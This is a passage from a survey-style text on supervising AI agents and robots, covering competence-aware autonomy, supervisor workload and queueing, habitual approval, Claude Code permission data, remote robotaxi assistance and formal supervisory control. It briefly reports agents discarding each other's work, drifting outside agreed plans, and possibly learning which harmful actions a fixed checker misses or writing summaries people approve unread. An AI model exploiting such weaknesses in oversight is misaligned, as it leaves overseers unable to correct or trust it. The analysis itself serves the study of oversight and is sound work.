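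Too much trust is harder to correct. If the person wrongly permits the robot to open a heavy door unsupervised, the robot gets no more feedback about that door, because level 3 involves none. Its domain model also keeps predicting success, because the method updates only the robot's estimates of the human. The same happens if the person was right at first but the robot's gripper has since worn out.

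The theorem's conditions on feedback require it to be consistent and follow fixed probabilities, but not to be correct, so a supervisor who approves everything without reading it would satisfy them. If the supervisor grants permission just as freely, the agent will converge to whatever level of autonomy is optimal under its own model, which will often be unsupervised operation.

A designer could reduce the risk by keeping some supervision after the agent has permission to work alone. If a person watched one door opening in 20, the average time per door would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 minutes, assuming no overrides. A gripper that had started to fail every time would fail at about 20 doors on average before anyone saw it. That many failures may be acceptable for opening doors, but not for overtaking.

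### Missing features

The agent can also misunderstand the human. Suppose a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and the supervisor approves only the push doors. If the robot's model does not distinguish the two types, the supervisor rejects half its requests and the robot cannot tell why. With the same times as before, asking first takes 3.75 minutes on average. If the robot could tell the doors apart, it could open the push doors unsupervised and leave the pull doors to a person, which would take 2.75 minutes on average.

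Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, treat apparently random feedback as a sign that the model lacks a feature. Their program looks for one in four steps:

1. It finds a situation that has occurred at least 30 times but in which it still cannot predict the human's response with confidence.
2. It searches the sensor data that its model does not yet use for the feature that correlates most strongly with the responses.
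3. It adds this feature, retrains its model of the human on 75% of the data and tests it on the rest.
4. It keeps the feature if predictions improve by a set margin and no other situation becomes too hard to predict.

The paper gives the confidence parameter as 0.95, which is outside the range its own definition allows. The value probably means that the program should be able to predict a response with at least 95% confidence.

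The test used another simulated campus. The robot's model initially included only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated supervisor also considered visibility, the size of a door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. It gave a random response 5% of the time. The test also included misleading features to make the search harder. In one building, for example, a door's colour always matched its size.

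The improved program found the right features and ignored the misleading ones. With random deliveries, it became level-optimal in nearly every state, while the standard system improved by only a few percentage points. On a single repeated delivery, the standard system was level-optimal in fewer than 40% of the states it visited, over 40 percentage points behind the improved program, despite using over 100 more signals. The improved program still missed the feature that mattered at crossings on this route, because it used only one crossing and had no others to compare it with.

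This method corrects the agent's model of the human but not the human's model of the agent. If a supervisor wrongly believed that the robot could not open red doors, the program would add colour as a feature because it best predicted the supervisor's answers. Basich and colleagues assume that the human understands the agent well enough to stop it from attempting things it cannot do. For cases where the human does not, they are investigating a signal that lets the human say they are unsure, so that the agent gathers more information before acting. They also suggest learning a separate feedback model for each supervisor, because two supervisors with different standards would otherwise look like one inconsistent person.

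### Learning from demonstrations

In both versions of the competence-aware system, the agent's underlying skill stays the same. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, use the human's help to improve that skill. Whenever a person steers the robot through a task, the robot records the demonstration and trains its own controller, a neural network, on it. The controller also learns from the robot's own attempts, and stops imitating a demonstration once it estimates that another action would be clearly better.

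Before each attempt, the system predicts how likely its controller is to succeed from that starting position. It uses only the 50 most recent attempts, because older ones describe a less skilled controller. If *p* is the predicted chance of success, *u* the uncertainty of that prediction and *F* the cost of a failure, the estimated cost of letting the robot try is

(1 − *p* − *wu*) × *F*,

where the weight *w* determines how much benefit of the doubt the robot gets. In the main experiments, a demonstration cost 1 and a failure cost 5. Rigter and colleagues assumed that the human always succeeds, so the robot should try whenever *p* + *wu* is at least 0.8. With *w* = 1 and a predicted success rate of 70%, it would try if the uncertainty were 0.15 but ask for help if it were 0.05. It tries more often when it is uncertain because it has more to learn from the result.

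In one simulation, a robotic arm pushed blocks across a table 1,200 times. Choosing case by case had an average cost of 758 to 820, depending on *w*. Collecting 200 to 400 demonstrations at the start and then leaving the robot to work alone had a cost of 934 to 1,029. In an easier navigation task, collecting 130 demonstrations at the start did slightly better than choosing case by case, with a cost of 349 compared with 358. But with 70 demonstrations the cost was 517, so this approach requires a good guess about how many the robot will need.

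Rigter and colleagues also had a real robot try to drive through a partly closed door 400 times with each method, using 142 demonstrations in both cases. Choosing case by case had a total cost of 442, compared with 517 when all the demonstrations came first, which works out to 60 failures instead of 75. This suggests that demonstrations are more useful when the robot asks for them where it is weak. However, the comparison covers only one run of each method, and total costs in the simulations varied considerably between runs.

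This robot's freedom depends on its own record of success, so a supervisor's false beliefs cannot limit it. However, the robot can also try a new situation without asking anyone, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is getting stuck in a doorway. For a riskier task such as overtaking, a designer could use the success record to decide when the agent should ask for more autonomy, and let a person decide whether to grant it.

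### Autonomy earned by record

In a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that greater autonomy for software agents should be "earned rather than granted by default". They recommend that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, and match the remaining checks to the risk and reversibility of each action.

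Some products already have levels like those of Basich and colleagues. According to the companion report, OpenAI's web agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences (roughly level 1), requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email (roughly level 2), and declines some high-risk tasks (roughly level 0). As described there, however, the levels depend on the type of action and not on how well the agent has done it before.

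The companion report does not say how good a record has to be. If an agent has edited 300 files without a mistake, its error rate on such edits is probably below 1%, but this is almost no help in deciding whether to let it delete a database. The record also becomes less useful whenever the developer changes the model. Bengio and colleagues concede that governance has not kept up with how developers grant and adjust autonomy.

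Usage data shows that people give agents more freedom over time. Anthropic studied its coding agent Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong, which would be a move from level 1 to level 2. Sessions that nobody watches would be at level 3, but approval settings alone don't show whether anyone is watching.

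The increase may have causes other than the agent earning users' trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, includes the caveat that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have taken time to change a setting they never wanted. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

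People also tend to grant permission more broadly than a competence-aware system would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In Basich and colleagues' terms, a user who allows every Python program in order to approve one harmless script has raised the agent to level 3 for nearly every action and state.

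Users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for review. Most of the requests were probably safe, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. An agent learning from these approvals could not tell whether a user had judged a command safe or approved it without reading it. It would probably learn more from people's responses to its plans.

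In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, with a program checking each action. An agent on those plans no longer has to build up a record with a new user before it can work without manual approval. Anthropic bases the change on tests and on data from many users' sessions. This pooled evidence can reveal rare failures that no single user would see, but not which files matter most to a particular company. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval during a session if the checking program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total.

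## The cost and limits of real-time human supervision

When an agent falls back on manual approval, somebody has to be free to answer it. This is rarely a problem with one agent, but a person supervising ten can give each only a tenth of their time on average. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many agents one person can supervise. It usually overestimates this number, because agents ask for help at the same time and because people miss problems, approve requests out of habit, run out of time to think and lose skills they no longer practise.

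### Neglect time and interaction time

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) builds the formula from two averages. *Neglect time* is how long a person can ignore an agent before its performance falls below an accepted level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

Suppose an agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While it works, the person has time for five other 2-minute interactions. They can therefore supervise six agents, the original one and five more. In general,

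number of agents = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich get the same result from the share of a person's attention that each agent needs. In the example, each agent needs 2 minutes out of every 12, or one sixth of the person's time, so one person can supervise at most six agents. They call this maximum the *fan-out*.

A designer can raise the fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but changing one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for longer, but the instructions would take so long to write that the person could end up with less free time. If neglect time doubled to 20 minutes and interaction time rose to 5, the person could supervise five agents instead of six. Slowing a robot down also lengthens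 its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it needs just as much help to finish the task.

The formula assumes identical agents. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each agent's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the rest of the group. This test can reject groups that one person could manage. Suppose one agent can work alone for only 3 minutes and twelve others for an hour, and every interaction takes 2 minutes. The person cannot help twelve agents in 3 minutes, so the group fails the test. But the person could return to the first agent after helping each one of the others and still reach all twelve within the hour.

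Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. In the first example, a supervisor who distrusted the agents and checked each one every 4 minutes could manage only three. One who trusted them too much would leave some of them stuck. In the paper's study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out.

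A software agent with a *50% time horizon* of two hours on a benchmark completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the person's time indicates how complex the task is, not how long anyone can safely leave the agent alone. The time horizon is therefore not a measure of neglect time. The agent might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or it might delete an important file within the first minute.

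### When several agents call at once

The formula also assumes that requests arrive one after another. In practice, two agents will sometimes need help at the same moment, and one of them has to wait. Suppose neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages of 10 and 2 minutes, following exponential distributions, and an agent does nothing while it waits. Standard queueing theory then gives these results:

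| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 8.4 minutes | 4.9 |

With perfect timing, six agents would keep the supervisor constantly busy, and five would be working at any moment. With random timing, only four are working on average, even though the supervisor is free 19% of the time. Adding agents gets slightly more work done, but each one waits longer, and the average number working can never exceed five.

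The right number of robots therefore depends on how much harm waiting does. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the maximum team size was always at least as high as the fan-out. The table suggests that this is because the supervisor can attend to extra robots in spare moments. Adding robots is fine if a waiting robot stops, but not if it is a drone flying towards danger.

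Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reach a much lower number for drones by adding waiting time to the formula:

number of agents = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

For the six agents in the table, this gives a limit of about three. The formula is cautious because it counts all waiting time as the supervisor's time, even though the supervisor may be helping another agent during the wait.

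Answering requests in a better order can shorten the queue. If a 10-minute request and a 1-minute request arrive together, answering the short one first cuts the total waiting time from 10 minutes to 1. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the robots covered ground much faster under its scheduling rule than under first-come, first-served. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) instead lets each robot decide whether to join the queue or continue alone and risk failure. This choice resembles the waiting-cost rule for a single agent, except that each robot's request also delays the others.

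Supervisors can also share their agents. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA report, studies teams in which *m* remote pilots jointly manage *N* aircraft. In the queueing example, two supervisors who share twelve agents reduce the average wait from 2.8 minutes to 2.0. However, each supervisor must then often help an agent they have not been following. If catching up adds 15 seconds to every interaction, the agents lose as much time as they did before.

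### The load of approvals

Approving an agent's actions one by one takes up much of a person's time. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each approval takes 10 seconds, the person spends 33 minutes of every hour on approvals. Two such agents would require 67 minutes of approvals an hour, which is more than one person can provide. The neglect-time formula gives the same limit. Each agent makes a request every 18 seconds and each answer takes 10 seconds, which leaves a neglect time of 8 seconds and a maximum of 8 ÷ 10 + 1 = 1.8 agents per person.

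Ten seconds may be enough to approve a command that lists files, but probably not one that changes a database. If each approval took 30 seconds, 200 approvals would take 100 minutes, and one person could not keep up with a single agent.

A supervisor also needs some free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit leaves 42 minutes an hour for approvals, enough for one agent at 10 seconds per action but not for two. By the same standard, the person with 10-minute agents should supervise four instead of six.

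Some designers want to keep the operator busy. In *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), a person demonstrates difficult movements to a fleet of robot arms that do the rest by themselves. The aim is to collect as many demonstrations as possible, so the same kind of formula, a ratio plus one, gives the *minimum* number of arms that will keep the person occupied. The paper adjusts this number to allow for breaks. A fleet of this size suits a person teaching robots that can wait, but it would overload someone trying to prevent accidents.

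The most direct way to reduce the load is to ask for fewer approvals. If only 20 of the 200 actions needed approval, a person could spend a minute on each and still supervise two agents within the 42 minutes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest specifying in advance what an agent may do alone and using programs for checks that require no judgement. They also suggest batching, in which an agent completes a unit of work and then presents all the changes together.

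Batching saves time if related actions are easier to judge together. If ten edits take 60 seconds to review as a batch and 100 seconds separately, batching cuts review time by 40%. The reviewer can also see whether the edits fit together. But the agent has already made all ten edits by then, so batching suits reversible changes. Mitchell and colleagues draw these suggestions from earlier research and do not test them on agents.

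Many developers put the main checkpoint before the agent starts work. Park and colleagues observed 19 developers and also analysed 102 Reddit discussions about coding agents, with almost 13,000 comments. Developers described plans that listed what the agent should not do, which files it could change and how they would judge the result. Some asked one agent to write the plan and another to criticise it. One said that a good plan allowed agents to work "for days without interruption", which would be a very long neglect time. These are developers' own accounts, not measurements, and some also complained that agents changed the criteria or added work outside the plan.

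### Fifty workflows and 3,000 robotaxis

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the engineer who created the JavaScript runner Bun, used AI agents to translate it from one programming language to another in 11 days. He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents wrote code and others reviewed it. The workflows covered different stages of the job, so they probably did not all run at once, but in one stage 64 agents worked in parallel. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. In the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, or about one every 5 seconds. A person who spent 10 seconds approving each set would have needed almost two hours to approve them all.

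Two AI reviewers checked each piece of code, and a test suite with a million checks tested the result. Sumner did not approve each piece himself. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs, looking for problems and changing the workflows that caused them. For example, about two minutes into the full translation, agents started running commands that could set aside or discard each other's unsaved work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid those commands.

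The project was unusually well suited to this kind of supervision because the old program showed what the new one should do, and the same tests worked for both. Sumner had also spent three hours discussing translation rules with the AI and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Agents without a reliable test suite would probably need more of his attention. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the agents, so his account is not independent.

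Robotaxi companies also have few supervisors for many machines. Waymo (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour a worker was on duty.

For one worker to supervise 43 cars, the formula requires a neglect time 42 times as long as the interaction time. If each request took a minute, each car could send one about every 43 minutes, or about every hour if workers should be busy no more than 70% of the time. Some cars are probably parked or charging at any moment, so those on the road could send requests more often.

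The ratio can be this high because the cars do the driving. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey its staff had never driven cars remotely on US roads. Some US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training.

Averages can hide surges in demand. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 300 cars send help requests at once. If each request took a minute, 70 workers would need more than four minutes to handle them all, and 300 cars could block many junctions in that time.

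Waymo's ratio may not apply to other companies. In February 2026, Senator Markey sent questions to seven operators of self-driving vehicles. His office (2026) reported that safety practices varied significantly between companies, criticised the industry's lack of transparency, and argued that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when no safety driver is in the vehicle.

### Loss of vigilance

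A supervisor with time to help an agent may not notice that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, nine of whom were military officers or trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. The drones flew themselves, but the supervisor had to change their plans when the mission changed unexpectedly, which happened 7 times in one session and 13 times in the other.

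Queues caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, while problems that an otherwise idle supervisor had not noticed caused 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in their formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

More automation helped only partly. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired their weapons by themselves unless the supervisor stopped them within 30 seconds. Supervisors solved problems faster than with the two simplest displays, but they still failed to notice some problems. Predicted capacity still fell by 36%.

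Another version highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users concentrated so much on improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the harder session, their drones waited significantly longer with unnoticed problems than those in the most automated version. An interface can help people solve problems while making them slower to notice new ones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are less certain than the overall finding that people overlooked problems.

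Monotony can also make people lose interest over weeks. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues worked after the fact, so the study did not measure how quickly they noticed problems, but it does show which interface changes helped. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced several:

- A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review. They valued this control, and it made the work more stimulating for some of them.
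- A page for sharing conversations gave them a sense of community, although most did not rate the work as more sociable in the questionnaire.
- Tutors could save difficult cases for later, which gave them a chance to discuss these with colleagues.
- They could also send messages to students, which made their own interventions more targeted.

Seven of the eight tutors felt more competent at the work afterwards, though the study did not measure whether they caught more mistakes. They still wanted a clearer goal. One realised that he treated something as a problem in one conversation and saw it the opposite way in another. Clearer standards would probably help more with this inconsistency than another change to the interface.

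### Habitual approval

People may also look at a request without considering it carefully. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A person who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and finishes sooner than someone who reads each request. At 200 requests an hour, a harmful one comes up every five hours on average, and the person may not find out that they approved it until much later, if at all.

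The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users does not prove that they approve requests out of habit, because the other 3% may have been the only requests that deserved refusal. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so their 39% rejection rate for plans does not show that plan approval prevents more harm.

Approving a plan can become a habit too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the agent departs from the plan, the earlier approval gives no protection unless a person or an automated system compares the agent's actions with the plan.

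Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether supervisors are paying attention by planting known errors among the requests they review. If a supervisor misses 5 out of 20, their estimated miss rate is 25%, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. An employer could respond with a break, different work or more training. The planted requests must be harmless if approved, and there must be enough of them to measure the miss rate without adding much to the workload.

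Response times can also help show whether a person is reviewing what they approve. A person who takes 8 seconds to approve both a one-line command and a 200-line script has probably not read the script. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use them to judge workers' performance instead of to improve supervision.

A system can make approval more demanding, for example by asking people to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption their approval depends on. If this adds 20 seconds to each of 200 requests, review takes another 67 minutes, so a designer can use it only for the few most important requests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

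Habitual approval could also affect future agents, because an agent trained on users' approvals may learn to write confident summaries that people approve without reading. People would then reject even less, and the training data would get worse. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how developers train models; they have not measured it.

### Too little time to understand

Even an attentive person may not understand an action before it takes effect. To judge whether an agent should delete a file, they may need to know what the file contains, which other programs use it and why the agent wants to remove it. With a coding agent, that information may be spread across its plan, its reasoning and the results of dozens of commands.

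If a careful reader can check 10 lines of code a minute, keeping up with the agents in Sumner's project at their peak would require 130 readers. The finished change added more than a million lines. At that rate, one person would need about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read them.

Showing more of the agent's reasoning does not necessarily help, because it gives the supervisor more to read. Mitchell and colleagues note that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. They still support better tools, including summaries that other programs check against the record of the agent's actions. Supervisors would then have less to read and more reason to trust what they read.

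Many developers do not try to follow everything an agent does in real time. One participant in the study by Park and colleagues read the agent's output for a while, did something else, and stopped the agent if something later looked seriously wrong. Another sometimes watched YouTube. In 30 of the Reddit discussions, the researchers found 366 passages about reviewing finished work but only 73 about monitoring agents while they worked. These counts measure what people discussed rather than how they spent their time, but they suggest that review is a larger part of the job than live supervision.

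Reviewing code after the agent finishes is reasonable when the agent works on a separate copy that nobody uses yet, but it is too late if the agent has already sent an email or changed a customer's account. Some developers make review easier by dividing the work into smaller pieces than they would use for their own work, each with a clear end point. One developer reported, without measurements, that this led to more success and better quality.

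### Loss of skill

Over time, a supervisor may forget how to do the work they are supervising. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person gets less practice but has to take over in rare, difficult situations that require more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that automating a system may increase the training its operators need.

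The loss of practice can be large. If a developer who used to fix 20 bugs a week gives 99% of them to an agent, they will fix about 10 a year instead of 1,000, and those 10 will probably be among the hardest. A newer colleague may never have learned to fix bugs alone.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. One study they cite as initial evidence found weaker connections in brain activity among people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is indirect, because the writers were not supervising an agent and brain activity is not a direct measure of skill. To test the claim about supervisors, researchers would need to measure how well people find and correct an agent's errors before and after months of using it.

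People might also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its task is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Neither point shows how much skill people will lose, and losing some skills may not matter if people can supervise well without them.

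Mitchell and colleagues' main remedy is to have people regularly do some of the work without AI. In the bug-fixing example, a developer who kept one bug a week would get five times as much practice as one who dealt only with what the agent couldn't fix. Some developers in the Reddit discussions already write the most difficult parts themselves, and one said that this forced them to understand what the agent was building. Employers have to allow time for such work, because a developer who has to produce as much as possible will probably give it to the agent. Mitchell and colleagues did not test how much practice would be enough.

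### What more staff can change

Some of these limits are mainly about cost. Twenty agents that each need 200 ten-second approvals an hour require about 11 hours of attention every hour. Keeping supervisors busy no more than 70% of the time would take 16 people. This would be expensive, but it would work as long as the agents could wait for an answer and 10 seconds were enough to judge each request. A larger team would also allow breaks and shifts.

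More staff would help less with habitual approval. If two people share the requests that one person used to handle, each sees harmful requests half as often. Having both check every request can help if they judge independently. If each misses 20% of harmful requests, only 4% will get past both. But if the second person approves whatever the first has approved, the miss rate remains 20%.

Work that depends on understanding the whole is also hard to divide. Each of the 130 readers needed to keep up with Sumner's agents would see only a small part of the code, so they might all miss that two parts did not fit together. Slowing the agents down or pausing them between stages could help more than adding another reader.

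Adding supervisors doesn't help when an agent finishes an action before a person can understand it. If an agent can send a confidential file out of a company in one second and a person needs 10 seconds to read what it is doing, even a hundred people watching would be too late. The company can solve this by holding the file until somebody approves the transfer. The number of supervisors then matters again, because it affects how long transfers wait.

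A system cannot hold an action for human approval when waiting would cause the harm. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, so a program has to decide whether to brake for a child in the road, because a remote worker would respond too late.

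## Automatic supervisors with guarantees

A program that brakes for a child in the road supervises whoever is driving. Mouaddib and colleagues allowed for such a supervisor in their 2010 model, although their test used a human operator. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list three kinds of supervisor for autonomous AI systems: people, rule-based programs, and weaker but reliable AI systems. They treat the amount of supervision as a separate question. For example, a program might check every action and a person only one in a hundred.

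Sometimes the program supervises a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, who was watching from another aircraft and could not reach the controls, told him three times over the radio to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

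Auto GCAS had only to predict a collision and perform one standard manoeuvre, without working out why the aircraft was diving. Designers can analyse a program with such a narrow job much more thoroughly than they can analyse a pilot or a neural network, and they can sometimes prove that it will keep a system safe.

### The model with a program as supervisor

Each part of the formal model that describes the human needs a new interpretation when a program takes over the role:

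| Part of the model | Human supervisor | Automatic supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Set of actors *I* | The human and the agent | The agent and a backup program, possibly with a human as a third actor |
| Capability *ψ* | Wray assumes the human can handle every state | The backup can handle only some states, which designers have to identify |
| Transfer function *ρ* | The human may not respond | The program responds unless its code, sensors or hardware fail |
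| Delay | Seconds or minutes, depending on attention | The time between checks, plus computing time |
| Cost | Every request takes up attention | Most of the cost comes from development and false alarms |
| Feedback *λ* | Answers vary and can change over time | A fixed program gives the same answer to the same input, right or wrong |
| Safe stop | A fallback if the human does not respond | Often the only thing the backup can do |

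The change in capability matters most, because Wray's proof that the driving model is strong relies on a human who can drive on every road. An emergency braking program can stop a car but cannot drive it to its destination, and it cannot stop the car in time if an obstacle is too close. The designer therefore has to work out exactly which situations the backup can handle.

An automatic supervisor also has to be able to step in without a request, but Wray's transition function gives unrequested transfers a probability of zero. Because the supervisor's decision is a fixed function of the state and the agent's proposed action, a designer can change that probability to 1 wherever the supervisor takes over.

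Unlike the supervisor in the 2010 model, a program does not have to build up attention one level at a time. But repeating a request to a program helps less than repeating it to a briefly distracted driver, because a bug that prevents one response will probably prevent the next.

Consistent feedback has a similar drawback. A competence-aware agent could learn a fixed program's answer to a question by asking once, but an agent could also learn which harmful actions the program misses and rely on it to miss them every time.

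### Veto and takeover

A program that refuses to send a payment has *vetoed* an action, but the agent stays in control and can try something else. A program that brakes a car has *taken over*, because it has replaced the agent's action with its own.

A veto is enough only if the system is safe without the action. Refusing a payment leaves the money where it was, but a car travelling at 20 m/s keeps moving at that speed if the supervisor refuses to let it accelerate. The formula for approval requests in competence-aware systems assumes that a refusal leaves the state unchanged, so it applies to the payment but not to the car.

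A veto can also fail in software. If an agent is halfway through moving a record between two databases, blocking the next step can do the same damage as a badly timed pause. A supervisor that could take over would restore the original record.

### Supervisory control theory

The standard mathematical theory of veto comes from factories and computer networks. In their 1989 survey, Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, model a system as a source of events, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. The supervisor can disable some of these events but cannot make any of them happen. A designer builds it in four steps:

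1. Describe every sequence of events that the system could produce.
2. Divide the events into *controllable* ones, which the supervisor can disable, and *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown or a lost network packet.
3. Specify which sequences are acceptable.
4. Remove every sequence from which an uncontrollable event could lead to an unacceptable one. Repeat this until there is nothing left to remove.

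The remaining sequences determine which events the supervisor enables at each point. If *K* is the set of acceptable sequences, *K̄* the set of all their beginnings, *L* the set of sequences the system can produce and Σ<sub>u</sub> the set of uncontrollable events, then *K* is *controllable* if

*K̄* Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

A specification is controllable if behaviour that has been acceptable so far remains acceptable after any uncontrollable event. Ramadge and Wonham show that every specification contains a unique largest controllable part. The least restrictive supervisor is therefore unique, and it disables an event only when it has to.

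They illustrate the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Each door is only for the cat or only for the mouse, and the supervisor can lock every door except one cat door between rooms 1 and 3. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. The supervisor must keep them from ever being in the same room and ensure that both can always return to where they started.

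Two situations show why the supervisor has to plan ahead:

- With the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the cat can walk through the door that the supervisor cannot lock.
- With the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, the supervisor can still keep them apart by locking every exit. But the cat's exits lead only to rooms 1 and 3, and the mouse's only exit leads to room 0. Neither can move without meeting the other or creating the first situation, so they would have to stay there forever.

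The least restrictive supervisor avoids both situations by letting only one animal out at a time. It locks the mouse in room 4 if the cat leaves room 2 first, and locks the cat in room 2 if the mouse leaves first.

*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can force some events to happen before others. Suppose the cat and mouse are factory vehicles that the supervisor can drive. With the cat vehicle in room 1 and the mouse vehicle in room 3, the supervisor could drive the cat vehicle into room 2 before it entered room 3, which would make the first situation safe. The second situation would no longer be a trap, because the cat vehicle could leave room 0 through room 1.

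Reniers and Cai distinguish the power to force an event from the power to prevent it. For example, air traffic control can make a plane land within 15 minutes, but nobody can prevent it from landing eventually. They prove that a least restrictive supervisor still exists when some events can be forced. They point out that many controllers in practice force events, so the original theory can be more restrictive than necessary.

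The main practical obstacle is that the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of machines. A machine that can be idle, working or broken has three states. Ten such machines have 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combined states, and 20 have about 3.5 billion. Ramadge and Wonham suggest building a separate supervisor for each requirement and running them together, but the supervisors can conflict. If one rule requires an agent to copy a customer's record before deleting it and another forbids copying customer data, the agent can never delete the record, even though each rule is reasonable by itself.

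### Shields

A *shield* applies the same kind of planning to an agent that learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) combine a set of safety rules with a simplified model of the agent's environment to form a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the agent chooses how to respond. An algorithm finds the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking a rule, no matter what the environment does. The shield permits only actions certain to keep the agent in this region.

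Their main example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, but a tank that started at 94 could be full before the valve is allowed to close. When the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres the next time the valve closes.

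Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A *preemptive* shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it a list of safe actions. A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent chooses and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The agent can also rank its preferred actions so that the shield can select the first safe one. The difference between veto and takeover is small here because the agent has to choose something at every step, so if "open the valve" is the only action on the list, the shield has effectively made the choice.

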